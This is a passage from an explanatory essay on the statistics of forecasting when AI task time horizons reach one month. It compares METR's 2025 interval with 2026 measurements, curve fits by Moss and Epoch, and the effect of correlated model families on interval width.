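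The paper gives two ranges for when the trend reaches one month. The introduction gives mid-2028 to mid-2031 with no confidence level, and the discussion gives an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Only the second matches the width of about two years given with the calculation, so it is the better one to quote.

The method is a percentile bootstrap of a ratio, which cannot return an unbounded interval, but that flaw hardly matters here because the slope is estimated precisely. Kwa and colleagues report that an exponential trend accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the log horizons of 12 frontier models (R² ≥ 0.96). With R² = 0.96 and n = 12, the slope's squared t statistic is (n − 2)R²/(1 − R²) = 240, so the slope is about 15.5 standard errors from zero. At 95% confidence, Fieller's g is then only 0.02. For a distant threshold, Fieller's interval would end later than the delta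 method's by about 2% of the estimated wait.

METR added older models to its data to get such a precise slope. Its first attempt used nine models from 2023 and 2024 and gave very wide error bars, and a fit to the 2024 models alone gave a different trend, with a doubling time of about three months. The researchers then wrote 66 tasks that take people less than a minute, so that they could measure models as old as GPT-2, from 2019. The added precision is real only if one straight line describes both the old models and the new ones.

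The newest model, o3, was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), a sign that the trend might not hold. When Kwa and colleagues extended the 2024–2025 trend instead, about half the probability for the crossing date fell in late 2026 and 2027. They had little confidence in this version because it used only seven frontier models, and they reported it as an alternative, separate from the main interval.

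### The forecast against the 2026 measurements

Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon for the leading model. Reaching 167 hours takes 2.6 more doublings, or about nine and a half months from that model's release at 3.6 months per doubling. The model was public by 20 November 2026, so on this trend the crossing comes no later than early September 2027. The 80% interval from 2025 starts about ten months after that.

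Other coverage of the same update used a longer horizon. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's statement that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the remaining 2.1 doublings would take about seven and a half months, which still points to a crossing in 2027.

The one-month crossing hasn't happened yet, so this compares two forecasts. But the 27 hours is a measurement, and the 2025 trend can be checked against it. A line that doubles every 207 days and reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 is at about 7 hours in November 2026, nearly two doublings below the measured horizon. A line that doubles every 166 days and reaches 167 hours in mid-2028, the early end of the interval, is still at only about 14 hours.

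Either the higher level or the steeper slope alone would move the crossing to just before the interval begins. If models were at 27 hours but still doubled every 207 days, the trend would reach one month around May 2028. If they were at 7 hours, as the old line predicted, but doubled every 3.6 months, it would do so around April 2028.

An 80% interval should miss one time in five, so a single early crossing wouldn't prove that the method was faulty. The doubling time is stronger evidence, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, well below the 95% interval of 166 to 240 days published in 2025. None of the perturbations could have revealed this, because each one refitted a single straight line to models released by early 2025. Adding tasks, attempts or resamples would have narrowed the interval around the same line. Kwa and colleagues warned that their chart left out future changes in the trend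 and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, which they said accounted for "the majority of our uncertainty".

Some of the difference may come from the tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, the November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Models did worse where the work needed judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. A 27-hour horizon on the new tasks may not equal 27 hours on the old ones. But if the old tasks would have given half that figure, the crossing would move only 3.6 months later, to the end of 2027.

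Cotra allowed for a change in the trend and did better. In January 2026, she calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. The 27-hour horizon reported in November is close to her January median, though it was measured on different tasks.

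### Which years belong in the fit?

Forecasters can allow for a change of speed by fitting only recent models, but they can disagree about where "recent" starts. METR (2026) published doubling times for several starting years when it enlarged its task suite in January. The last column of this table uses each doubling time to project when the horizon will reach 167 hours. The projections start from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, about five doublings short of that threshold.

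| Models in the fit | Task suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | original | 196 days | 162–223 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | original | 165 days | 129–211 days | February 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | enlarged | 131 days | 107–161 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | original | 109 days | not given | May 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | enlarged | 89 days | not given | February 2027 |

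The dates span 17 months, although all five lines start from the same model. The starting year of the fit affects the date more than the task suite does. Moving it from 2019 to 2024 on the original suite makes the crossing 14 months earlier, while changing the suite for the 2023 fit makes it 5 months earlier.

The 2023 starting point is a weakness because some of the early doublings in the fit needed little gain in ability. Between GPT-4, in March 2023, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, horizons crossed most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Any forecast for 167 hours also assumes that difficulty keeps rising steadily with length well beyond the suite's longest task.

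### Testing dates on a curve

Instead of choosing a starting year, a forecaster can let the trend bend. The simplest way is to add a term to the line:

y = a + bx + cx².

If c is positive, growth speeds up, and if c is negative, it slows down and eventually reverses. The fitted height on any date is still a weighted sum of the estimated coefficients, with weights 1, x and x², so its standard error is easy to compute. Fieller's test of each candidate date works as before, except that q comes from Student's distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom, because the fit now has three coefficients.

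Under the usual assumptions about the errors, the resulting set has exactly 95% coverage for any crossing date of the true curve. This holds for every curve that is linear in its parameters, meaning that each unknown coefficient only multiplies a known function of the date. Coverage is approximate for curves with unknowns in an exponent or a denominator.

The six-model example shows what the extra coefficient costs. The residuals of the last three models mirror those of the first three with opposite signs, so the bends cancel out and the best estimate of c is exactly zero. The fitted curve is the original straight line, and it still reaches 128 hours in month 32. But the 95% set, which ran from month 23.9 to month 54.4 for the straight line, now starts at month 18 and has no end. (It also includes dates before month −10, which belong to curves that fall and then rise.)

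The data show no sign of a bend but don't rule one out. The standard error of c is 0.0113. If c is one standard error above zero, the trend reaches 128 hours in month 22.7. If it is one standard error below, the trend peaks at just under six hours around month 19 and never reaches 128 hours. The interval now has a late end only if c, instead of the slope, is significantly different from zero, and showing that takes much more data.

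Unlike a sloping line, a curve that can peak may never cross the threshold. If the fitted curve levels off well below the threshold, the test may reject every date and leave an empty set. This is a reasonable result when the trend really does stop short, and the 95% coverage applies only if there is a true crossing date.

A forecast made from such curves therefore also needs to include the probability of never crossing. With flat priors on the coefficients, and with the slope at the centre of the data held at 0.25, about 42% of the probability for the six models lies on curves that peak below 128 hours. A forecaster could discard those curves and publish the middle 95% of the remaining dates. That interval would be finite, but it would assume that the crossing happens. Once the probability of never crossing exceeds 2.5%, the middle 95% of all outcomes has no latest date.

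The trend could bend up or down. Kwa and colleagues note that if an AI could complete every task that experts can, however long, at a given success rate, its time horizon at that rate would be infinite by definition. If anyone ever builds such an AI, the trend must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They expected automated AI research to speed the trend up and limits on computing power to slow it somewhat.

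They did not fit curves of either kind for their forecast, because they thought the extra parameters would overfit 12 models that a straight line already described well. Curves with a ceiling are especially hard to fit before growth starts to slow, because their early part looks like an exponential. METR warns that small differences in the data can then give wildly different ceilings.

### Four curves, one set of data

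In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four curves to the same measurements: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. Moss fitted everything together in one Bayesian model, whereas METR estimates the horizons first and the trend afterwards. In Moss's model, each AI has an ability, each task has a difficulty that depends partly on its length, and ability follows the chosen curve over time.

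All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about six points, and by about three when Moss added METR's older measurements. They gave very different dates:

| Trend in ability | One month: mean | One month: 95% interval | 125 years: mean | 125 years: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
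| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never crosses | – | almost never crosses | – |

Moss took the 125-year threshold from a forecast of when AI can automate coding. It equals 1,500 months of work, or 10.6 doublings beyond one month. Those doublings take nearly four years on the straight line, which has a doubling time of 4.3 months, and about two years on the quadratic, whose doubling time keeps getting shorter. The gap between the two curves' mean crossing dates therefore grows from 10 months at the one-month threshold to 31 months at the 125-year threshold.

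Each interval in the table assumes that its curve is right. The straight line's 95% interval for a one-month horizon is only 14 months wide. Giving equal weight to the straight line, the quadratic and the power law, and treating each set of dates as normally distributed, widens it to about two years, from March 2027 to early 2029. Adding the S-curve with the same weight puts about a quarter of the probability on never crossing. The median then moves from March to June 2028, and the 95% interval no longer has an end date. Moss writes that priors dominate here, and equal weights are also a judgement, because two curves that fit similarly well aren't necessarily equally plausible.

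Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so the measurements contained almost no information about it.

The date also depends on how success is defined. On the straight trend, an AI reaches an 80% success rate on a one-month task of average difficulty in February 2029. It reaches an 80% chance of success on a randomly chosen one-month task in October 2030, because some tasks of that length are much harder than average. This 20-month gap is longer than the gap of about a year that Moss gives in summary. On the quadratic trend, the gap is 11 months, because a faster trend covers the same difference in level sooner.

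The November 2026 figures favour the bending curves. A crossing by early September 2027 comes before the straight line's interval begins but falls inside the intervals for the quadratic and the power law. The change of tasks weakens this comparison, and a straight line that became steeper in 2026 would also explain the November figures.

### Which curves predicted later models?

Forecasters can also judge curves by how well they predict the results of AI models left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves in this way on four measures of capability: METR's time horizons, Epoch's index of many benchmarks, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

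The eight candidates were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line with at most one break, a line with a logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. (Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer.) Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of the record and measured its errors on later models. It then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the process until the data ran out. The main score was the typical error on models released within six months after the last one used in the fit.

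On three of the four measures, including METR's, Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best, with reasoning models starting with a one-off jump and then improving about two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the single line fit best, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

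Epoch checked how firm the ranking was by dropping observations and seeing whether another curve took first place. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these checks counted as a best performer. Several accelerating curves did about as well as the separate lines on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. Epoch describes the procedure as approximate, not as a formal test.

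This is better evidence than a close fit to past data, but it tests the curves over only six months, or about one and a half doublings at a doubling time of four months. Opus 4.5 was five doublings short of the one-month threshold when it came out. Curves that agree over six months can disagree by years at a distant threshold, as Moss's curves do. Epoch also allowed the bent curves to bend only upwards, and none of the eight has a ceiling, so the comparison can't show whether Moss's S-curve deserves less weight. Epoch published no crossing dates.

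If the reasoning models have their own straight line, Fieller's method gives an interval for its crossing date directly, with only those models as data. The record is shorter, however. With evenly spaced releases, Sxx grows roughly with the cube of the record's length, so halving the record divides Sxx by about eight and multiplies g by about eight, if the slope and scatter stay the same. But g also falls with the square of the slope, so a trend two to three times as steep has a g four to nine times smaller, which offsets much or all of that increase. A short, fast trend can therefore give as narrow an interval as a long, slow one, apart from the larger Student-t multiplier that comes with fewer models.

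The interval is exact only if the forecaster decided in advance which models belong to the new trend. Someone who splits the record where the chart appears to bend uses the same data to choose the split and to fit the trend, and the usual formula leaves out the uncertainty about where the split should go.

### Related models count for less

All these fits also depend on how many independent observations the data contain. Companies release models in families whose successive versions share training data, methods and often much of their code. Opus 4.6, for example, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If one version is above the trend line, the next probably is too, so the second adds less information about the slope than a model from an unrelated laboratory would.

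An extreme case shows the effect on the interval. Suppose that each of the six invented models has a twin with the same release date and the same horizon. The fitted line doesn't change, but a regression program counts 12 observations instead of six:

| | Six models | Twelve, counting each twin |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the slope | 0.043 | 0.027 |
| Student-t multiplier | 2.78 | 2.23 |
| g | 0.226 | 0.058 |
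| 95% interval for the crossing | month 23.9 to 54.4 | month 27.1 to 39.9 |

Including the twins moves the late end of the interval more than 14 months earlier, even though they add no information. Counting each pair once gives the correct g, which is about four times as large.

Real models' errors are partly correlated. If each model's error has a correlation of ρ with the next one's, a long record of n models carries about as much information on the trend as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, 12 models count as four. This kind of dependence makes the slope less certain, while an error that all the models share equally does not. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, which shows how similar the models are but doesn't give the value of ρ.

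Dependence between data points was extreme in two of Epoch's four ways of preparing the data, which turned a handful of releases into a value for every day. Values for neighbouring days are almost identical, so leaving out a single day would test almost nothing. For the daily data, Epoch therefore left out continuous blocks containing 10% of the points. Forecasters can handle related models in a similar way by resampling whole families together, as METR already does with families of tasks.
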